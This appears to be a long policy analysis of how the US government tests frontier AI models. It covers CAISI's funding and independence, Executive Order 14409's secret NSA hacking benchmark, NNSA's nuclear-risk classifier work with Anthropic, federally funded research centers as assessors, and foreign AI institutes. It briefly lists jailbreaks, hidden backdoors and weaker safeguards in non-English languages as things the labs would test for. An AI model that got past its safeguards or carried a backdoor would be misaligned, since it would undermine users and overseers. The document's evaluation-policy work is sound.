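The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, roughly matching UK AISI's budget. IFP now considers this amount a minimum because it wants the center to prepare for AI that automates much of AI research. With the staff of 184 that IFP had earlier proposed, $84 million comes to about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs, which is more than twice the figure for the Software Engineering Institute.

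IFP also considers CAISSI's autonomy more important than its size. Autonomy here means a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, freedom to advise the whole government, and powers such as placing staff inside AI companies. IFP also wants CAISSI to fund some of the companies' safety work, such as by subsidising computing for teams that try to make models behave as intended. Funding and testing the same companies could create a conflict of interest, since CAISSI might be reluctant to find that a safeguard it had paid for didn't work.

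Congress has been more cautious. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, the bill is limited to $20 million because House rules prevented a larger sum. Some members had wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan.

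The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a warning about a profitable product. IFP would rather keep it in Commerce, close to the government's experts on chips and export controls. A move would put the center under a different secretary, but the White House could still give that secretary orders.

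### What money would fix and what would need a law

More money would help most with the testing itself. A center with 184 people could assign several experts to each subject, so that one resignation would not end a line of work. It could test several new models at once, repeat surprising results and watch its agents in real time. It could also write new tests more often, which matters when a model can go from failing UK AISI's hardest range to solving it every time within a few months.

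Some of the problems are legal as well as financial. The civil service pay cap would still apply to most of a larger staff unless Congress or the personnel office allowed exceptions. The secure computing site in the CAISI+ plan would be of limited use for closed models if no developer agreed to hand over its weights. The plan suggests only that the White House study whether the center needs the power to demand access to models or issue subpoenas. Without such power, the government could spend up to $275 million setting up the center and still need developers' permission to use it fully.

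A legal right of access would also need enforcement. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a clear legal right to information from the Energy Department but still has trouble getting it. An AI law would need to penalize developers that refuse access and set a deadline for granting it that leaves enough time to finish testing before release.

Money would not have prevented the halt to publication or the removal of Burns. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would at least help insulate it from political influence and make it harder to abolish. But a law that only named the center and listed its duties would leave the commerce secretary in charge of its reports and staff. A more useful law would require officials to publish results by a fixed date, with a narrow exception for dangerous details, and to tell Congress whenever they used that exception.

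A fixed term for the director would offer only limited protection. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term by law, but President Trump dismissed the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. The bureau still published employment figures afterward because many people expected them and would have noticed if they stopped. Publishing model evaluations on a regular schedule, whatever the result, could give them some of the same protection.

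None of the main plans for CAISI focuses on this kind of independence. The CAISI+ plan comes closest, with multi-year funding, a Government Accountability Office review after three years, and a National Academies study of the center's scientific rigour. The review and the study would help outsiders judge the quality of the work but would not stop an official from withholding a particular report.

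UK AISI has no such protection either. It has published freely because ministers have let it, and because its results have so far embarrassed AI companies more than the British government. If a minister had promised a developer's model to the health service and the model then tested badly, the minister could do to UK AISI what the White House did to CAISI in June.

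## Testing by intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories

UK AISI and CAISI are civilian bodies, but many of the people who know most about nuclear weapons and state hacking work in secret. In the United States, some work for the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying and codebreaking agency, which employs its own staff. Others work for the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which contractors run. The NSA and the laboratories now help test frontier models.

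### Why some tests need classified knowledge

In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only published material. They had a credible design by 1967. This was an early version of what AI evaluators call an uplift study, which measures how much closer some form of help brings people to a dangerous goal. Only experienced weapons designers could judge whether the physicists had succeeded. Judging an AI model's advice on building a bomb takes the same expertise, because an outsider can't tell whether a fluent answer is useless.

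US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if its author used only public sources. A correct answer from an AI model could therefore be secret, and a private evaluator could not publish it. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show which steps are hardest.

OpenAI said in safety documents published in early 2025 that its tests of nuclear risk used only unclassified information, which limited what it could conclude. It said a full assessment would need the government's help.

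Hacking tests depend less on classified knowledge, as UK AISI's work shows. It helps mainly with questions about particular targets, such as how well a model would do against a foreign military network. Classifying a benchmark also keeps it out of models' training data, but a tester can do the same by not publishing the questions.

Governments could instead share some secrets with developers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments. Sharing would improve developers' own tests, but governments would still have to rely on the developers' account of the results.

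### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order allows a preview period of up to 30 days, while an earlier version would have set it at 90. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the earlier version hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

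The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

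NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not require NSA's director to consult it about a particular model.

A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners for access.

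The order rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The legal website Just Security argues that the order couldn't have created one anyway, because that would have required a new law or an existing legal power that the order doesn't invoke.

Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days that the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and much longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it is a maximum, and it leaves little time to design a test for an unexpected ability.

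The order is narrower than its title suggests because its benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a chemical weapon would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and doesn't make clear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

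### What is known about the August framework

On 4 August 2026, White House officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret, but not the framework. The White House still did not publish the framework, and an official told reporters that the lack of a secrecy requirement didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026).

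Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table compares the order with their accounts, as Axios and Nolan reported them.

| | Order, June 2026 | Framework, August 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clear definitions of either |
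| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Excluded |
| Who is involved | NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies review the models |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with models as close to public release as possible |
| Security | Protections against leaks, theft and insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

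Nolan thinks the limits on employees' access may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a new model during the review. That would be significant because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing. But a review that starts close to public release would miss most of the months when a company might use a model internally. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose their most capable systems at any stage of development.

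Excluding open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves a different gap. The government can test these models without permission once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, but a warning would be more useful before release because the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) notes that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open models on the day developers learned of the exclusion.

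It isn't clear how much agencies have used the framework. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency was talking to leading developers, but did not say whether any had given it an unreleased model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which suggests that American agencies were by then reviewing models before release. They may have been doing so under CAISI's older agreements.

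The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to UK AISI.

### How voluntary the reviews are

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable ten days after Trump signed the order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day and, Fortune (2026) reported, called its decision voluntary. In early July, the administration cleared the model for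 wider release.

Critics with very different politics called this licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

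The critics are right that a developer now has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order says. The government may have gained a way to pressure a company that refuses access, which UK AISI and CAISSI lack. But this pressure comes from export controls and the fear of them, and there is no public standard that a company can try to meet. The pressure also depends on who is president, and a developer on good terms with the White House may have less to fear.

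### What the weapons laboratories have done

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, an undated page written before CAISI got that name, describes testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and the department has systems that can hold classified data. Laboratory staff also use testbeds for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The risks they look for include help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The page gives no test designs or scores, so readers can't use it to judge how good the tests are.

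The best-documented example is NNSA's work with Anthropic. NNSA, which sponsors the weapons laboratories, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment in April 2024. The detailed findings are not public, but a later stage of the work produced something Anthropic could describe openly.

Anthropic wanted to detect users seeking help with a nuclear weapon. NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, which didn't want to hand over its customers' private conversations. NNSA experts therefore wrote an unclassified list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, and tested it on a few hundred artificial examples. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and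 raised no false alarms.

That is a good result from a small test. Suppose 150 of the examples were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a 2% error rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 20,000 of them. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic caught these errors with a second system that looked at groups of related conversations.

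The project showed that a weapons agency can turn secret knowledge into a tool that a company can use without security clearances. But the published figures measure the classifier's performance, not how much Claude itself could help someone build a bomb.

In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI planned a test in which experts and novices would carry out standard biology tasks, such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, with help from GPT-4o. Unlike a written exam, this could show whether a model's advice works in a real laboratory.

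Los Alamos has also kept a closed model on its own computers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for use by all three weapons laboratories. The laboratory later moved the machine to a classified network. This shows that a leading developer will trust a government site with a valuable model. The secure site in the CAISI+ plan would depend on such trust. However, the model was installed mainly for scientific research, and a developer could still forbid a laboratory using its model to remove the safeguards or publish test results.

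These laboratories are GOCOs, so they offer some direct evidence about using that arrangement for AI testing. They have cleared staff, secure computers and nuclear expertise that an ordinary AI institute would struggle to build. But they have not published a series of comparable results as UK AISI has, and contractor operation gave them no right of access to a developer's model, so the nuclear work went ahead only because Anthropic agreed to it.

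### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation program that includes classified testing and assessments by independent third parties. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over information including code, training data and model weights.

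A company that didn't comply could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The ban on release would matter much more to a leading developer than the minimum fine, which would not be enough to deter one on its own. Anthropic, for example, had employee costs of more than $18 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

The bill would solve the problem of access and bring in the weapons laboratories' expertise. But the Energy Department also wants to use frontier models in its own research, so it would be regulating companies whose products it needs, as it did at Rocky Flats. The third-party assessments would help only if the department could not suppress them.

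In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote. They argued that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before its pre-election recess, and Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

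### Checking a secret test

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer decline to share its model, but NSA can label the model a "covered frontier model" without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned in an X post quoted by Breaking Defense that NSA decides using a benchmark the company "can't see or contest". A faulty setting could give a model the wrong score, and the company might never find out, because officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

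NSA has good reasons to hide the benchmark's questions. The questions could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. But NSA could publish the number of tasks, the number of times it repeats each test and the margin of error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that important decisions about AI should rest on verifiable evidence, and not entirely on faith in institutions.

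Outsiders with security clearances could check the rest. Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's work on nuclear weapons, and experts from the weapons laboratories or federally funded research centers could rerun NSA's benchmark. This would catch technical mistakes but do less to reassure smaller developers, who complain that they can't see the rules their larger rivals have read. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

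Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Civilian control doesn't guarantee this, as CAISSI's halted reports show, but the public did notice when the reports stopped. Civilian and national security agencies could also divide the work. In October 2024, President Biden made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. He assigned classified tests of hacking ability to NSA and tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department. CAISSI and NSA still cooperate, and in October 2026 NSA announced their joint guide to handling AI incidents.

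*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the order on different grounds, arguing that any workable mandatory system would have to be built on a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous. This is a fair point, but a mandatory system would make outside checks even more important, because an error could then keep a product off the market.

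A civilian AI institute that works with NSA would need enough expertise to judge NSA's advice, as NIST's experience with encryption shows. In 2006, NIST published an encryption standard that included a random-number generator from NSA. A year later, researchers at Microsoft showed that the generator's designer could have built in a way to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that NSA had deliberately weakened it. A panel of outside experts then told NIST to employ more cryptographers so that it could assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

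### The state as tester and user

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on using AI for national security. In it, he told defence and intelligence agencies to work closely with industry and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. NSA therefore has to use these models as well as judge which are dangerous. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August.

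The NSA already uses Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One, citing The New York Times. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported in May. Using a model in real work can also reveal faults that a benchmark misses, and an agency that depends on a model has a strong interest in knowing whether it is reliable.

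An intelligence agency that uses AI models has interests that differ from the public's. If a new model finds an unknown flaw in common software, the public is usually safer if the software's maker fixes it quickly, while the agency may want to keep the flaw secret for use in its own attacks. The government has a process for weighing these interests, but the NSA plays a leading part in it. An agency that wants early access to powerful models also has a reason to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" low. The order requires protections covering how the government uses a model during the review, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an agency may use a model for spying while testing it.

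The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this conflict can damage testing. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In March 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. NSA is part of the same department, so Anthropic could be asked to give NSA its next model while the department was punishing it for limiting military use of its current one.

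AEI, a conservative think tank, called the result a "self-inflicted blind spot". It argued that the designation had made it harder for Anthropic to warn the government about what its new models could do, and that this partly explained why Mythos surprised officials. NSA later obtained exceptions that let it use Anthropic's models, but the administration's export controls caused parts of the agency to temporarily lose access to Mythos 5. A testing body that depended on the same access could have lost it in the middle of an evaluation.

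The courts have not settled the dispute. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has some influence over its models, so others could face the same argument if they refuse a military use. That gives them a reason to prefer a tester outside the Pentagon.

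## Laboratories run for the state by universities and non-profits

A developer that distrusts the Pentagon might accept testing by a university or a non-profit. The usual American form for such a body is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 41 FFRDCs, sponsored by 12 agencies. They range in size from Los Alamos to centers that spend only a few million dollars a year. Together they spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, published by NCSES, the federal office for science statistics.

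### How an agency creates and renews a center

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires a center to meet a special, long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. In 2025, officials issued a shorter version of the rules for agencies to use until formal rulemaking, according to *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

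The shorter version, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), lists the steps for creating a center. The agency must verify that no existing source can do the job. At least 90 days before issuing the contract, it must publish a notice and invite comments, unless a law requires the center. It must also notify the White House science office, control costs, and define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work that should go to ordinary companies. The agency needs enough in-house expertise to judge the results, and its head must approve the plan. Changing an existing center's basic mission requires the same steps.

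The agency and the center then sign a sponsoring agreement lasting up to five years. It sets out the mission, whether the center may work for anyone else, and who gets the assets if the relationship ends. Before each renewal, the agency must review whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could do it, and whether the center has stayed objective, up to date and cost-effective.

A center can see sensitive government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It can't compete with companies for federal contracts, and it can work for other agencies only when the private sector can't supply what they need. According to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), such restrictions are partly meant to limit conflicts of interest among staff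 who see sensitive information. But the ban on competing doesn't cover the center's parent organisation, so a university could run an AI testing center for the state while another of its departments sold similar tests.

The privileged access is less useful for AI than it sounds, because the rule doesn't require developers to hand over unreleased models. Even access to ordinary suppliers' data can be slow. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) examined a three-year pilot that the Pentagon started in 2017 to speed up the sharing of contractors' data with its centers.

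### When the operator owns the site

Some of the centers are government-owned and others are privately owned, though official reports have disagreed about this. The Congressional Research Service used to describe them all as government-owned but dropped that description in its 2026 edition. GAO's *Federal Research* (2008) calls them privately owned.

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state can replace the operator and keep the site and most of the staff. When the operator owns the site, as the Aerospace Corporation does, the sponsor could lose both by ending the contract, so its threat to leave is weaker. But operators can stay for decades under either arrangement, so ownership isn't the only reason they stay. The non-profit RAND has run Project Air Force, a policy research center, since 1946, and Battelle has run the Energy Department's government-owned Pacific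 Northwest laboratory under the same contract since 1964.

An AI laboratory could mix the two arrangements, with the operator providing the offices and the state owning the secure computers, test code and results.

### A launch check and a missile defence review

The Aerospace Corporation, which checks whether rockets carrying military satellites are ready to launch, has one of the better records at an assessment task. It described this work to Congress as the product of 43 years of running a center for the national security space program (Aerospace Corporation, 2003). The corporation was praising its own service, but the history of the Titan IV rocket gives that praise some support.

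In the early 1990s, the government changed how it checked launches as part of a purchasing reform. Three Titan IV launches failed between August 1998 and April 1999, and the U.S. Air Force (1999) found that poor engineering and workmanship had contributed. Before the last one, someone had entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in the upper stage's flight software, and nobody had tested the software with the final values. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, a review led by retired general Larry Welch recommended returning to earlier methods, including independent reviews.

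All 11 Titan IV launches after the review succeeded, whereas four of the previous 28 had failed. Even if the risk of failure had stayed at one in seven, the chance of 11 successes in a row would have been about 18% ((6/7)¹¹ ≈ 0.18). Aerospace had also worked on the rocket before the failures, and the review recommended other changes, such as clearer accountability. The launches are therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence for independent checks.

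Aerospace also took part in a less successful assessment, which GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes. In 1996, Nira Schwartz, an engineer fired by the defence company TRW, sued it for misleading the government about missile defence software. She later also alleged that TRW had exaggerated how well the software could tell a warhead from decoys. A support contractor, Nichols Research, examined the software, but a Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective. The missile defence office then turned to five scientists from three FFRDCs: Aerospace, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Livermore.

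The five scientists reported in January 1999 that the software was well designed and that TRW had described its results accurately. But they used flight-test signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, about a third of those collected, rather than processing the raw data themselves. They also used only 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. GAO concluded that their work could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim. The Justice Department relied partly on their report when it declined to join the lawsuit in March 1999.

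The missile defence office had wanted an answer from the available data in one to two months, but the review took about eight. Officials from two scientific societies told GAO that the scientists were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program, while Justice Department officials saw no reason to doubt the scientists' independence. The team received the data only after TRW had processed it, so even a completely independent team could not have checked TRW's handling of it.

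Nichols, an ordinary contractor, had gone further in one respect by obtaining TRW's code and running it on its own computers in 48 simulated scenarios. An FFRDC that received only a developer's test scores, or transcripts the developer had selected, would be in much the same position as the five scientists.

### Independence, cost and drift

Wider reviews of FFRDCs have also had mixed results. In 2019, GAO found that the conflict-of-interest policies at the Pentagon's five policy analysis centers complied with the rules. But in 2008 it found that the homeland security and health departments did not specify how their centers should prevent conflicts among individual employees. At an AI laboratory, that gap could let an employee who owns shares in a developer influence a test of that developer's model.

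Sponsors also don't always know how well their centers perform. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) recommended giving the Pentagon office that oversees the department's ten centers better access to information on their performance. In 2024, GAO criticized the Department of Homeland Security for assessing its centers with incomplete surveys of the people who used their work.

Agencies differ in how often they open these contracts to competition. The Pentagon has usually renewed its contracts without competition, and in 2009 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed possible competitors before renewing its Jet Propulsion Laboratory contract. The Energy Department holds competitions more often, but said in 2009 that new contractors had in most cases performed no better overall than the old ones. Congress worries less about competition than about centers taking on work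 that companies could do. Its yearly defense spending laws have barred the Pentagon from establishing new FFRDCs since 1993, and Congress also limits how much staff time existing ones can spend on the Pentagon's work.

The Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses, the smallest center on the Congressional Research Service's list, is a useful precedent for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission created it in 1987 because many experts on nuclear waste worked for the Energy Department, which was expected to apply for a licence to bury the waste. The commission needed experts who did not depend on the applicant, much as an AI testing body needs experts who do not depend on developers. The planned repository at Yucca Mountain later stalled, and the center spent only $4.4 million in fiscal 2024. A narrow mission makes a center less likely to drift into other work, but more vulnerable when political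 priorities change.

### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a much broader mission for the National AI Laboratory, a center it wants the Commerce Department to sponsor. The laboratory would develop tests that predict how models perform on real tasks, then turn those tests into technical standards. It would look for security weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors and leaks of private data. It would also test foreign models, help decide which models and chips need export controls, and respond quickly to sudden developments.

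CAISSI would oversee the laboratory and coordinate standards and technical policy within government, while a separate foundation would raise private money for NIST's work. Commerce would probably have to strengthen CAISSI before it could supervise a laboratory many times its size.

Commerce would also have to show that no existing source could do the work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University concentrates on defence and NIST's existing FFRDC on cybersecurity. It concedes that companies and universities already do some of the proposed work but considers their efforts insufficient. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, has long argued that companies can do some of the engineering work that goes to FFRDCs, and private AI evaluators might say the same.

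Another problem is that the laboratory would help promote American AI exports while looking for faults in American models. Trusted tests could help exports in the long run, as the Federation of American Scientists argues. But a bad result for a leading American model could reduce sales immediately, and the laboratory would report to a department that wants those sales.

The smaller of the proposal's two versions would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is on the scale of NIST's existing center, which spent $23.6 million in fiscal 2024. The Institute for Progress's plan for CAISSI implies a cost of about $457,000 per person, so $23.6 million would pay for about 50 people. A staff of that size could show whether the idea works but could not cover every task on the list.

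The full version would be on the scale of the 700-person Software Engineering Institute, whose federal research spending reached $147.4 million in fiscal 2024, nearly 15 times CAISSI's budget. Neither version would train models on an industrial scale. The Federation of American Scientists expects computing to cost millions of dollars a year, mostly for testing models that others have trained. Its plan would not give the laboratory legal power to obtain closed models.

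### Existing centers as assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a quicker use of FFRDCs in another paper for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu objects that, under Executive Order 14409, NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and applies it. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate existing centers as outside assessors, placed between developers and the agencies that make the final decision. The paper names four candidates:

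| Center | Operator | Federal research spending, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | $1,431.7 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1,360.6 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | $147.4 million |
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | $85.2 million |

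These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on developers for money. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorize it. But cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, so Liu's version would be more independent of industry.

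Assessors at any of the four centers would be less independent of NSA, because its parent, the Defense Department, sponsors all four. The Institute for Defense Analyses' center also does much of its work for NSA itself. The assessors would therefore have reason to avoid a public dispute with their main customer. A center with a civilian sponsor, or a small panel that included critics, could check some of their work.

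The limit on staff time could also be a problem. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers was well above the limit, so some work had to wait. In past years, Congress has exempted work funded from intelligence budgets from the limit, so its effect would depend partly on which budget paid for the assessments.

The executive order gives agencies up to 30 days with a model, but the missile defence review took eight months. The assessors could save time by checking NSA's benchmark before a new model arrives, then rerunning a sample of the tests on that model. They would need the raw outputs and their own access to the model.

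### Singapore, Canada and France

Other countries have started AI institutes quickly by placing them in existing organisations. In May 2024, Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre already had S$50 million in public funding.

Singapore's institute ran a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the British and American institutes in late 2024. In 2025, it led a larger exercise that included Canada and France, to test whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, about 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and people had to check the AI systems that graded the answers. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and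 UK AISI led those on cybersecurity.

Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out the institute's projects that the government requests, and CIFAR, a non-profit, funds its academic research. This gives academics some independence from ministers, but grants for separate research projects don't create a permanent team that can test each new model. Through 2025, Canada's main published model tests were the joint exercises.

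France announced its institute in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry coordinate four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, which gives regulators technical advice on digital platforms. LNE had tested AI products, such as speech recognition software, for years. France took part in the joint tests of language models and agents. A network can draw on more kinds of expertise than one small institute, but each member has its own budget and priorities, so urgent work could be left with no member responsible for it.

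The joint exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. They offer little evidence of how well these institutes could judge a closed model before release. None of the three can compel a developer to provide such a model. In France, European Union law gives that power to the European Commission.

### Is 18 months too slow?

The Federation of American Scientists expects a new FFRDC to take about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. NIST published the first notice for its cybersecurity center in April 2013, and the operator's contract was signed 17 months later, in September 2014. If Commerce published a notice in January 2027, it might sign a contract in mid-2028, and the operator would still have to hire people and build tests.

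That is too slow for testing the next few generations of models. For example, two models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range within months. If tests were designed when Commerce announced the laboratory, they could be too easy by the time it opened. The delay matters less for measurement research and evaluator training, which should stay useful for longer than any one benchmark.

The public notice takes only 90 days, and Congress could remove the notice requirement by ordering Commerce to create the center. Choosing an operator takes longer. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that a competition for one of its laboratories took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

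The law allows a sponsor to choose an FFRDC's operator without full competition. That could save months, but Commerce would have less chance to compare candidates or discover their ties to developers. Limiting competition might also favour a familiar operator such as MITRE, which already runs six of the 41 centers. The small version of the laboratory would be quicker to staff but would have to follow the same legal steps as the full one.

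The fastest option is to buy work from an existing center. With the sponsor's permission, Commerce could contract directly with the Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory, perhaps within a few months. Commerce would have to document why private companies could not do the work, and the Pentagon's projects might still come first. NIST could also assign AI cyber testing to its own cybersecurity center, but chemistry or biology tests would probably require changing the center's mission and issuing another public notice.

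Using existing centers for urgent tests makes sense while Commerce sets up the small version of the laboratory. The risk is that temporary contracts become permanent and the expertise stays with defence contractors. Commerce can reduce that risk by writing into the first contract that it owns the test code and raw results, and by sending CAISI staff to work on the tests.

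## Government evaluators stationed inside AI companies

A testing center run by a university or non-profit would still need a developer's permission to examine a closed model before release. Congress could instead leave the models and computers with the company and station public employees there with a legal right to examine the models. Nuclear and banking regulators have stationed inspectors on site for decades.

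### The SAFE AI Act

Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, want to apply this arrangement to frontier AI. They published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent organisations to test models.

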